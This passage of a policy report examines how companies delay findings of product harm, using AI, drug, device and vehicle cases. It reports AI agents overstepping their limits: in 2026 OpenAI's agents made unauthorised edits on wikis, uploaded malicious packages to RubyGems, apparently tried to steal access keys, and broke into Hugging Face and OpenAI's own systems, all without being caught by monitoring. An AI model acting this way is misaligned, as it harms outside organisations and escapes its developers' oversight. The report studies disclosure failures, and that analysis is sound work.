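Suppose customers complain about 30% of the harmful mistakes and about 0.1% of the other tasks. Support then has about 130 complaints, of which 30, or 23%, concern a harmful mistake. Neither department has a case that is more likely than not to be a harmful mistake. But if complaints and flags are otherwise unrelated, about 28 tasks have both, and 27 of those are harmful mistakes. Someone who matched the two lists would be about 96% sure that any task on both was a harmful mistake.

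Someone has to be assigned to match the lists. A fast-growing company may not have thought to do this, and privacy rules may stop engineers from reading customers' complaints. These explanations are less convincing if the company already matches the same lists to find customers who are about to leave, or if an employee proposed the comparison and a manager refused because of what it might reveal.

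Many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without calling them harms or incidents, according to Sean McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Engineers can use bug reports to repair a product without anyone having to state that it hurt someone.

### Why lawyers limit written findings

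McGregor attributes much of this reluctance to lawsuits. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. An honest, detailed account of how a product hurt someone would help engineers prevent the next injury, but it would also help the victim's lawyers. He therefore thinks the companies best able to understand AI failures are the most reluctant to document them. He has spent eight years trying to get companies to share incidents, but he gives no measurements to support this judgement.

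In American law, legal privilege generally keeps confidential what a client and a lawyer write to each other for legal advice, and it gives some protection to documents they prepare for an expected lawsuit. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the provider could not hide its agent's logs by emailing them to a lawyer. But it may cover an analysis of the logs. A company therefore has a reason to let its lawyers hire the investigators and decide what they write.

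The best evidence of how this works comes from data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. They found that lawyers leading a breach response often tell investigators not to recommend improvements and restrict who inside the company sees the conclusions. Some ask for no written report.

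The lawyers have reason to worry that a written investigation could be used against the company in court. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on a large data breach. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar report anyway for business reasons. A lawyer who reads that ruling may conclude that it is safest not to have a report written at all.

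Interviews cannot show how often these habits leave the cause of a breach unknown, and an investigator can still explain the cause over the phone. For a company with a duty to report, though, an oral conclusion is nearly as convenient as no conclusion. If an investigator tells the provider's lawyer that the agent deleted the visits, the provider probably has its finding, and privilege would not excuse it from reporting the facts. But a regulator who later reads the files would find only "cause undetermined".

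A company can also have honest reasons to involve lawyers. Early explanations are often wrong, and an engineer who writes "our agent did this" on Tuesday may learn on Thursday that the calendar firm's update caused the incident. A jury might see only Tuesday's message. Lawyers also stop the deletion of logs and remind companies of reporting deadlines. Involving them is easier to defend if the engineers still get the full explanation and the regulator still gets the facts.

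McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. This would probably make products safer, but it could also produce many repairs like the hospital provider's limit on cancellations, from which other companies and regulators learn nothing.

### Meta's halted research

According to court documents, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began to study whether a product caused harm and then stopped. The research concerned social media rather than an AI incident.

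In a filing made public in November 2025, plaintiffs suing Meta say the company worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. They also quote an employee who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

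Meta replied that it stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had quoted selectively. The method may have been flawed, since participants knew whether they had given up Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them might have expected to feel better and reported that they did. Researchers could have tried to address this, for instance by also recording sleep or by asking a comparison group to give up a different app. The flaw is therefore a better reason to distrust the result than to stop looking for a more reliable one. The filing also includes only what the plaintiffs selected from a large body of documents, and it cannot show what other research Meta did instead.

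Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. Sattizahn said lawyers controlled what researchers could study and record. Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. That number is evidence against a general ban on such research, but lawyers could still have blocked the studies most likely to find harm.

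The plaintiffs obtained the research documents and brought them into court even though the research had been stopped. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and McGregor reports that about two thousand other lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. Another company's lawyers could conclude that hiding a bad result is dangerous, or that it is safer never to start the study, which is what Wagner thought manufacturers of toxic chemicals had learnt.

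### Misuse and research results

Classifying an event as misuse can also make the question of cause seem irrelevant. The case may then go to employees who close accounts rather than to those who look for faults in the model. OpenAI's terms of use forbid so much that a harmful conversation will often violate them, as the company argued Adam Raine's did. Even when the misuse label is accurate, as when someone lies to a chatbot to get dangerous instructions, a company that wants to know the cause will also ask whether its safeguards worked as intended.

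Calling an event a research result has a similar effect. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to study it, and most of what they see hurts nobody and belongs in a paper about the model. A research team will want to know why the model behaved that way and whether the next version still does. If an event outside the company goes only to that team, the company might not ask whose systems the model reached and who needs to hear about it, as a security team would.

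OpenAI distinguished between misalignment and security incidents in September 2026, when it explained why it had not disclosed its agents' activity on a German wiki. It had treated that activity as misalignment, meaning that an AI system did not follow its developers' intentions, and the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. The Next Web considers the distinction real because the break-in had security consequences for another company.

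### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

The table gives the known dates for four incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted on other organisations' systems, or in which researchers believe they did.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders made the link | Official notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From May 2026, for about two months | Weeks before 4 September, and possibly before July's break-in | Late August | The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had a report, but not when it arrived |
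| RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June, mostly on 11 and 12 May | Not public | Published on 11 September | None known before 11 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | By 12 August | No outside discovery known before OpenAI's email | Email to the responsible agency on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | July | July | OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in July | OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office |

#### The German wiki

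DseWiki is a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there while searching the internet for unauthorised activity. Stan (2026) stresses in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that the researchers had no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems.

Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) made the discovery public on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learnt of the activity weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first said it could not meaningfully comment on a report it had not seen. The next day it acknowledged that its agents had written to several sites, but according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents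 hijacked a German wiki* (2026), it did not say what it had known or when.

In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in, partly because visitors from its internet addresses viewed the wiki shortly before the agents' activity stopped. This is good evidence that someone at OpenAI had noticed the site, but weaker evidence that its leaders knew, because an engineer could have stopped the activity without telling anyone who decides on disclosure.

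If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI had a finding and delayed disclosing it, so the wiki incident is not mainly a case of strategic ignorance. But four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. If they are right, OpenAI deliberately left wider questions open. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. The four people are anonymous, OpenAI's denial is specific, and no public document shows which account is correct.

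According to Nolan, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague in Congress had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. By refusing, a company can withhold information from the public without making a false statement.

OpenAI's explanation was that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, testing or use, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which does set deadlines, but agrees that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the Code's categories.

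#### RubyGems

RubyGems hosts reusable software packages for the programming language Ruby. It suspended new user registrations from 12 to 16 May 2026 after receiving a large number of malicious packages. At the time, SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* blamed unnamed "threat actors".

Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of package names contained "oai", and the tasks overlapped with those of the wiki agents, which OpenAI had by then acknowledged as its own. A detection tool also classed the packages it checked as written by AI, but that does not show whose AI wrote them. The overlap in tasks is stronger evidence than the names, because anyone can put "oai" in a package name.

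The researchers worked from public packages and conversations with the sites' operators. They had no access to the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI holds, and could not tell whether an apparent attempt to steal users' access keys had succeeded. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents' tasks had been benign and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. The company was still investigating on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

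In a post of 12 September 2026 about the researchers' report, the software developer Simon Willison writes that OpenAI either could not tell from its past logs that its agents had attacked RubyGems, or knew and chose not to contact the RubyGems team. He thinks both explanations for the company's silence are bad.

Other possibilities lie between these two. OpenAI may have had adequate logs that nobody had searched for mentions of RubyGems. Or a research team may have seen the activity and filed it as odd behaviour on a harmless task, without learning that it had led RubyGems to close registration. Some employees would then have known what the agents did, but nobody would have connected it to the damage.

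Later events make it less likely that OpenAI lacked usable logs. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity. It had also found the Medicare breach by going back through its records. OpenAI could probably search for one well-known site too, unless its logs from May were worse than those from June. Kitts and colleagues also report that agents used RubyGems packages when they broke into OpenAI's own systems, which would have given its investigators a reason to search for that name.

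The public evidence indicates that OpenAI probably could have made the link to RubyGems sooner than outsiders did, but it does not show that the company knew about RubyGems before September. Nobody has published the internal records that would show whether OpenAI tried to make the link and, if so, what it found. OpenAI's statement that it could not confirm the serious allegations may be accurate, because any evidence of stolen keys may be in RubyGems' server records.

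#### Medicare and Hugging Face

In the Medicare case, the breach happened in June, and OpenAI's first known record of it dates from August. The company may honestly have missed it until then, since an agent's visit to one government portal could easily go unnoticed among millions of other actions. But by waiting until September, the company was in effect deferring, even if it meant to be thorough.

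OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in promptly compared with the other cases, although Reuters notes that the break-in went undetected for more than a week. Classifying it as a security incident probably helped, because security teams have established steps for telling the people affected. OpenAI may also have acted faster because breaking into a company's systems is plainly worse than writing on a dormant wiki. A third possible explanation is a higher q, the chance in the earlier model that outsiders prove the link. Hugging Face runs a large technical platform and might have traced the break-in itself, whereas DseWiki had little traffic and few people to notice. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as the public knows only about incidents that someone disclosed or found.

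The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, had to investigate for itself. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that on 5 October the foundation announced it had found activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. The agents' heavy traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Without OpenAI's logs, it may not be able to say more about the outage.

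### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases, including behaviour it cannot yet explain, and sets targets in business days.

OpenAI's framework includes unexplained behaviour, so the company does not need to find a cause before it publishes. This removes one reason to leave an inquiry unfinished, and in this respect the framework is better designed than a law that requires reporting only after confirmation. The targets also make delay visible, provided they run from a moment the company cannot postpone. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. At least some of these would probably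 have stayed internal under the company's earlier practice.

The main objection is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. It can judge that an event was misuse, or too minor, and outsiders will not see the cases it leaves out. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan before the framework appeared that "voluntary disclosure has its limits", and asked legislators to extend the existing laws. Mowshowitz likewise argues that AI companies should not decide whether to disclose such events.

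In OpenAI's defence, someone has to do the initial sorting, and only the company currently has the records. Critics can also hold it to its published criteria, but only if they learn of an omitted case some other way, as they did with the wiki. A company can withdraw a voluntary framework when reporting becomes expensive, and no regulator can fine it for missing its own targets.

### The European Commission's inquiries

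The Commission may be able to learn more than journalists have. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and in November it asked both for more information about recent incidents. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It had not yet announced either investigation.

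Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, which would make the distinction between a research result and an incident even more important. If the Commission has jurisdiction, it can require a provider to hand over documents and fine one that refuses. It could ask OpenAI for the date of its report about the wiki, the first internal message that mentions RubyGems, and any rejected request to widen the investigation.

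## How drug and device makers have delayed the same finding

Drug and device makers in the United States must report many serious harms without first establishing that their product caused them. But in the largest studies, about one in ten urgent drug reports and more than one in eight device reports reached the government late. Companies can still have other ways to delay reporting when the law doesn't require them to establish cause.

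### Grading the cause in one patient

Doctors can seldom prove that a drug harmed a particular patient, because most of the symptoms that drugs cause also occur in people who never took them. Drug safety specialists therefore grade how likely it is that the drug caused the harm. One common grading system comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish body that collects safety reports from around the world. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes its six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional and unassessable. "Conditional" is a temporary category for cases where the assessor is still seeking information. The system's guidelines are deliberately loose, so the grade depends on the assessor's judgement.

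The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, replaces some of that judgement with ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury from drugs, lists the points for each answer. A total of 9 or more classifies the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable one, 1 to 4 as a possible one, and 0 or below as a doubtful one.

The woman on a blood thinner, for example, took ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice and was in hospital five days later with a bleeding stomach. The scale can grade whether the ibuprofen caused the bleeding, but not whether the chatbot caused her to take it.

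| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this reaction? | Yes, bleeding is a known side effect | +1 |
| Did it start after she took the drug? | Yes | +2 |
| Did it improve when she stopped? | Unclear, because doctors also treated the bleeding | 0 |
| Did it return when she took the drug again? | Nobody tried | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it alone? | Yes, the blood thinner | −1 |
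| Did it return with a placebo? | Nobody tried | 0 |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in her blood? | Nobody measured | 0 |
| Did it change with the dose? | The dose stayed the same | 0 |
| Had she reacted this way before? | No | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | Yes, doctors saw the bleeding with a camera | +1 |
| Total | Possible | 3 |

Another assessor could reasonably reach a different grade. Under the instructions, a risk factor is not an alternative cause, and she might count the blood thinner as a risk factor. If she ruled out an ulcer and every other explanation, the fifth question would score +2 and the total would be 6, or "probable". If nobody looked for other explanations, the answer would be "do not know", which scores 0, and the total would be 4, or "possible". Failing to investigate other explanations can therefore keep a case from being graded "probable".

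Assessors disagree in practice. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011), seven specialists separately applied the Naranjo scale to 40 suspected drug reactions that had put children in hospital. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second set of 40 cases gave 0.44. Agreement was lower for liver injuries. In a Spanish study of 225 cases cited by LiverTox, two reviewers using the scale agreed on only 45%, with a kappa of 0.17.

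The specialists also chose the top grade, "definite", in only 12 of 560 gradings across both sets (about 2%), although they had unanimously judged several of the cases definite before adding up the points. Gallagher and colleagues then wrote their own scale, the Liverpool tool. When the same people used it to grade the first 40 cases from the same records, 45% of their gradings were "definite", compared with 3% under Naranjo. If a law required companies to report only "definite" cases, how often a company had to report would depend on which scale it chose.

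A better scale might narrow these differences, but the Liverpool tool did not when Mouton and colleagues tried it on 48 cases from South African hospitals. Pairs of raters agreed on 22 cases using the Liverpool tool and 34 using the looser WHO-Uppsala categories.

### American rules for drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks about the cause of a harm while a company is testing a drug, but mostly stops asking once the drug is on sale.

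In a clinical trial, the sponsor (usually the drug company) must report a serious and unexpected event if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. The rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, defines this as evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event. One case of a rare condition that drugs often cause, such as certain severe skin reactions, can be enough. So can a single tendon rupture, if ruptures are otherwise uncommon among the people taking the drug. For common events, such as heart attacks in a trial of elderly patients, the sponsor reports them if they occur more often in the treated group than in a control group.

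According to *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials*, the FDA told sponsors in 1997 to report an adverse event whenever they could not rule out a causal link. A 2003 proposal would have made that wording binding, but it met with objections, and the 2010 rule required reports only when evidence suggested a link. Sponsors had been sending the FDA many uninformative reports.

Suspicion is enough to trigger the trial rule, but the rule has a weakness similar to one in the AI laws. Sponsors have 15 days to report, counted from the day the sponsor "determines that the information qualifies", so a slow determination delays the deadline. To limit this delay, the FDA requires sponsors to promptly investigate all the safety information they receive, and to report unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reactions within seven days of first receiving the information.

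eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a company to report any serious and unexpected event in a patient who took its approved drug, "whether or not considered drug related". Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. The company must report the event within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information, and it investigates and sends follow-up reports afterwards. Under the rule, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

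This is an event trigger, except when the company learns of the event through a study of a drug already on sale. It then must file an urgent report only if it "concludes that there is a reasonable possibility" that the drug was the cause. The company may therefore have to report a death within 15 days if a doctor calls about it, but if a study nurse records the same death, the deadline applies only if the company reaches that conclusion.

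### American rules for devices

Medical device makers must report a death or serious injury if their device "may have caused or contributed" to it. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. They generally have 30 days after learning of the event, or five working days when the public needs urgent protection.

The FDA reads "contributed" to include harm from poor design, bad labelling or a user's mistake. A device maker therefore cannot avoid reporting by blaming the nurse, whereas the hospital's AI provider might try to blame the clerk under the European Commission's draft guidance. A maker need not report an event if someone with medical training reasonably concludes that the device played no part. This is nearly the reverse of a confirmation trigger, because the company needs a finding to justify not reporting.

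Thirty days is slow by international standards. The EU's device rules allow 10 days to report a death and 15 for most other serious incidents, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators. The EU later used the same two numbers in Article 73 of the AI Act.

### Late drug reports

*Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) measured how well drug companies met the 15-day deadline. It examined 1,613,079 first reports of serious and unexpected events from January 2004 to June 2014. For each, it compared the date the company recorded receiving the information with the date the FDA received the report.

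According to Healio's *Reporting of serious AEs to FDA often delayed by drug companies* (2015), companies missed the deadline for sending the FDA 160,383 reports of serious adverse events, or 9.94% of the total. About 2.5% of all the reports, roughly 40,000, took more than 180 days and were at least five months overdue.

Companies were about a quarter more likely to send a report late if the patient had died. They sent 88.3% of these reports on time, compared with 90.7% when the patient had not died, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. The link between death and delay also appeared in an analysis that took several factors into account.

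This pattern would appear if companies held back the most damaging news, but also if they took longer to check deaths, for instance while waiting for an autopsy. The researchers accept that checking may explain some of the delay, but point out that the rules do not allow extra time for it. Checking is also a poor explanation for the longest delays, since a company can send what it has by day 15 and add the autopsy later. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) reports that the researchers see no plausible practical reason for delays of several months. Still, the difference between deaths and other events is only 2.4 percentage points, and the dates in a database don't show what anyone at a company intended.

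The true amount of delay is probably larger, because companies supply the date of receipt themselves and the study could not count events that they never reported or had classed as not serious. Andrews notes that the FDA had written to companies to complain about both wrong dates and downgraded events.

Companies also risked little by missing the deadline. Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published the study, wrote that nobody had disciplined a company for doing so. In the earlier model, F was close to zero for lateness. Weak enforcement may therefore explain some of the delay, which would then have occurred under any trigger.

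### Late device reports

A similar study of devices appeared ten years later. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4,432,548 first reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* breaks them down:

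- 71% arrived within 30 days
- 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days
- 9.1% took more than 180 days
- 15.5% had missing or impossible dates

The dates show that 13.5% of the reports were late. Some headlines put the figure at nearly a third by also counting all the reports without usable dates. Those may have been late, but a careless clerk or a badly designed form could equally explain a missing date.

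Device makers reported deaths late less often than other events, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. By BMJ Group's counts, they were late with 7.4% of reported deaths, 12.8% of injuries and 14% of malfunctions. This is evidence against the idea that companies generally delay reporting the worst news, but it is fairly weak because manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

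Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, reports that three manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (BD) with 25.2%, Medtronic with 19.5% and Dentsply with 10.1%. Thirteen devices accounted for about half. Large companies send more reports of every kind, so these shares do not show that the three were late unusually often. But they suggest that a regulator could address much of the problem by dealing with a few companies.

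According to MedTech Dive, BD said the reports came from a search of 2 million service records going back to 2018, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020, and not from delayed customer complaints. If so, BD was correcting an old failure, and a company that had never searched would have looked better in the study. But BD had held those records all along. Technicians had written down what was wrong with the devices, and apparently nobody had considered whether the problems should be reported to the FDA.

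Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. Schneider describes a glucose monitor that accounted for about 42,000 late reports, or 7% of the total. Its maker steadily filed reports on time for most of the period, then filed every late one in the month it recalled the device. The company may have held them back until it had no choice, or engineers investigating the fault may have recognised signs of it in old complaints that had seemed harmless. Everhart and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether reports were late because of deliberate withholding or slow checking, but stress that the rules forbid late reports in either case.

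Internal records can say more than dates can, and inspectors obtained some of them in the next two cases.

### Roche's unread reports

In 2012 inspectors from Britain's medicines regulator found about 80,000 reports that Roche, a Swiss drug company, had collected through a support programme for patients in the United States. Some dated back to 1997, and in 15,161 of them the patient had died. Roche had not assessed whether the reports described suspected side effects that it had to pass on to European authorities.

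The European Medicines Agency made the findings public that June. It said nobody knew whether the patients' illnesses or the medicines had caused the deaths. Many of Roche's drugs treat cancer, so a large number of deaths among the people taking them was to be expected.

Roche acknowledged that it had not fully complied with the rules and said the failure was unintentional. It then went through the backlog. In November 2013 the agency concluded that the missing information did not change the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines it had reviewed. The agency had already opened an infringement procedure against Roche, the first of its kind, which could have led to a large fine. The European Commission appears to have closed the procedure in 2017 without imposing a fine.

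The outcome fits Roche's account reasonably well, because the reports turned out to contain no scandal worth hiding. But Roche could not have known that before reading them. For up to 15 years, it had neither confirmed nor rejected a link in any of these cases, and for most of that time no regulator knew there was anything to assess. The staff who spoke to patients presumably saw their job as helping with treatment, and a programme like that can produce thousands of safety reports without its staff recognising them as such.

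### Philips's breathing machines

Philips, a Dutch company, sold machines that blow air through a mask to keep people with sleep apnoea breathing at night. The machines contained foam to muffle their noise. In some of them the foam broke down and could release particles and chemicals into the air the patient breathed.

FDA inspectors who visited Philips in 2021 wrote that the company had known of the problem with its foam since 2015 or earlier. They listed at least 14 tests, assessments and other records from April 2016 to January 2021 that raised concerns about the foam. Yet between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the FDA only 30 reports that it linked to the foam breaking down, none of them about an injury or a death.

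In June 2021 Philips began a recall that grew to more than 15 million machines. According to MedTech Dive, an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica later found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA. Many more reports followed the recall, and by the end of September 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000, including 561 that mentioned a death.

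Philips said that it had received few complaints about the foam for the number of machines in use, had evaluated each one as it came in, and had acted once it understood the significance of the problem in early 2021. This defence has some merit, because a customer who finds black specks in a tube has not obviously suffered a serious injury, and an employee who judges that complaint on its own could honestly close it. But the tests and assessments gave the company a reason to read the complaints together, and a malfunction can be reportable even if nobody has been hurt yet.

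The 116,000 later reports do not prove that the foam injured anyone. Publicity prompts people to report, and many users of these machines were already ill. Philips later published tests that it said showed the most widely used machines were unlikely to cause appreciable harm, but the FDA considered the testing inadequate. In April 2024 Philips agreed to pay about $1.1 billion to settle claims for injuries and medical monitoring, without admitting that its machines had caused any injury. That month a court order largely stopped it from selling new sleep apnoea machines in the United States until it met a list of conditions.

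Three years after the recall, the company still had not conceded a causal link. If the rule had required reports only once causation was confirmed, the company could have argued that it owed the FDA no injury reports.

### What companies still decide

Gailmard and colleagues want an AI reporting system modelled partly on those for drugs and devices. They argue that a company has less discretion when it must report actual events than when it must disclose risks it has assessed itself. However, someone at the company still has to notice an event and decide what kind of event it was.

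Companies can disagree with regulators over whether a piece of information counts as a report. Roche had patients' accounts in a support programme, BD had technicians' notes and Philips had complaints about specks. Each company could delay without making a finding about the cause, because the information stayed in a part of the business where nobody treated it as safety data.

Whether a company classes an event as serious also affects how soon it must tell the FDA. It must report an unexpected hospital stay within 15 days, but if it classes the event as not serious, the event goes into a periodic report. For a drug that has been on sale for more than three years, periodic reports are annual and due within 60 days of the anniversary of approval. An event the company learns of just after one anniversary can therefore go unreported for about 14 months.

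The date of receipt is also open to dispute. In March, a doctor may mention a patient's death to a salesman, who may not tell the company until May. If the company counts from May, its report will appear on time in its own records and in any study based on them.

These choices are narrower than whether to investigate a cause, and inspectors can check them more easily. An inspector can find a hospital stay in a patient's chart, or compare a salesman's email with the date on the form. Nobody could check in the same way whether a company was right to call the cause of a death undetermined.

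The studies cannot show how much the event trigger helped, because they had no comparison group of companies that had to report only confirmed harms. The grading experiments allow a rough estimate. If companies had waited for a definite cause on the Naranjo scale, and their cases resembled those of Gallagher and colleagues, they would have had to report only about one case in fifty to the FDA. Under the actual rule, they sent more than 1.4 million reports on time in ten and a half years. Sending a tenth of the reports late was a serious failing, but a confirmation trigger would probably have caused a much greater loss.

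### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI providers have almost the same organisational problem. If the law required a report whenever a patient came to serious harm after an appointment disappeared, the hospital's provider could still log the phone call as a scheduling complaint. Its support staff are no better able than Roche's were to recognise a reportable event. A provider could also call the bleeding a complication of the patient's illness and not classify it as serious.

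The scientific methods for investigating drug harms apply less well to AI. Ibuprofen is the same substance in every packet, so specialists can combine cases from different countries and decades. An AI provider may change its model several times a year, and Gailmard and colleagues point out that companies that adapt a model to their own use can introduce new risks, so ten similar incidents might involve ten different systems. Complex medical devices with frequent software updates are probably a closer match than drugs.

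Several of Naranjo's questions also depend on knowing the dose. A doctor can ask how many tablets the patient took and whether she got better when she stopped. A dose of chatbot advice is harder to define. The number of messages is a crude measure because one bad answer may matter more than many harmless ones.

AI is easier to study in one respect, because an engineer can replay a prompt without hurting anyone. Giving a patient the suspect drug again would provide strong evidence of whether it caused the harm, but it is often unethical.

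The largest difference between medicine and AI may be that nobody has a role like the doctor's in reporting harm from AI. A doctor examines the patient, asks which drugs she takes, knows that drugs have side effects and can write to the FDA without the manufacturer's help. Ma told Andrews that only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports in 2013 went directly to the agency, but a company that knows a doctor could report the same case still has a reason to report it first. The emergency doctor who treated the man on the blood thinner would have asked about his tablets and his last dose, but probably not about which software had cancelled his appointment.

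## How manufacturers have put off deciding that a product is defective

American car makers have more control over when they report than drug and device makers do. A car maker must notify the regulator within five working days of determining that its vehicles have a safety defect, and the deadline doesn't start until it makes that determination. General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall cars whose ignition switch could disable the airbags, and for nearly all of that time it had not formally decided that they were defective.

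### The five-day rule for vehicles

Under the federal Safety Act, a manufacturer that learns of a defect in its vehicles and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tell the owners, and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA's 2014 *Consent Order* with GM gives the deadline for notifying the agency as five working days after a defect "has been determined to be safety related."

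The maker therefore has to conclude both that its cars are defective and that the defect is dangerous, and it can postpone either conclusion. It also has a strong reason to wait, because its cost of reporting (R in the earlier model) includes repairing every affected car.

Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* reports that manufacturers began 88% of the 997 American recalls in 2025 without any involvement by NHTSA. But this figure covers only defects that led to a recall and does not show how long manufacturers took to decide that a product was defective.

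### *United States v. General Motors*

In 1983 the government sued GM over 1.1 million "X-cars" from the 1980 model year, alleging that their rear wheels could lock too early during braking. GM had never conceded that the cars were defective. It asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson refused in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1983).

Jackson (1987) restated the rule from that decision in his final judgment. A manufacturer cannot escape its duties "by the expedient of declining ... to reach its own conclusion" about whether a defect affects safety. The duties apply if it "actually determined, or it should have determined" that its vehicles have a safety defect.

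GM nevertheless won the case. After 113 days in court, Jackson found that the government had not proved that the cars were defective. Tests had found nothing in the brakes that explained the many complaints, and X-cars were no more likely than other cars to be in skidding accidents. GM's internal documents showed that its engineers had worried about the brakes, but GM had no duty to determine that the cars were defective if they were not.

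Under the ruling, a manufacturer can't avoid its duties by failing to reach a conclusion, but the regulator must prove what the manufacturer should have concluded. In this case both sides could at least test the cars, because many were still on the road.

NHTSA has since applied the same idea in its enforcement. According to NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Factors* (2016), a maker must report within five working days after it "knew or should have known" of a safety defect. NHTSA had first proposed to treat a company as knowing whatever any of its employees knew, even if they had not told one another. Car makers objected that they needed time to process information and investigate. The final rule allows NHTSA to attribute employees' knowledge to the company but does not require it to. NHTSA also considers whether the company has a working process for getting information to decision-makers.

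A dispute with Hyundai shows how a maker can put off deciding that a defect is a safety problem. Metal debris from manufacturing could make some of its engines fail. In June 2015 Hyundai told NHTSA that it did not consider this a safety problem, partly because drivers would usually hear a noise or see a warning light before the engine stalled. It recalled some cars that September but only extended the warranty on later models, which it did not recall until 2017. NHTSA asserted in its *Consent Order* with Hyundai that both recalls may have been late. Hyundai disagreed but accepted a $140 million penalty, $40 million of which it could spend on its own testing and data analysis.

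### GM's ignition switch

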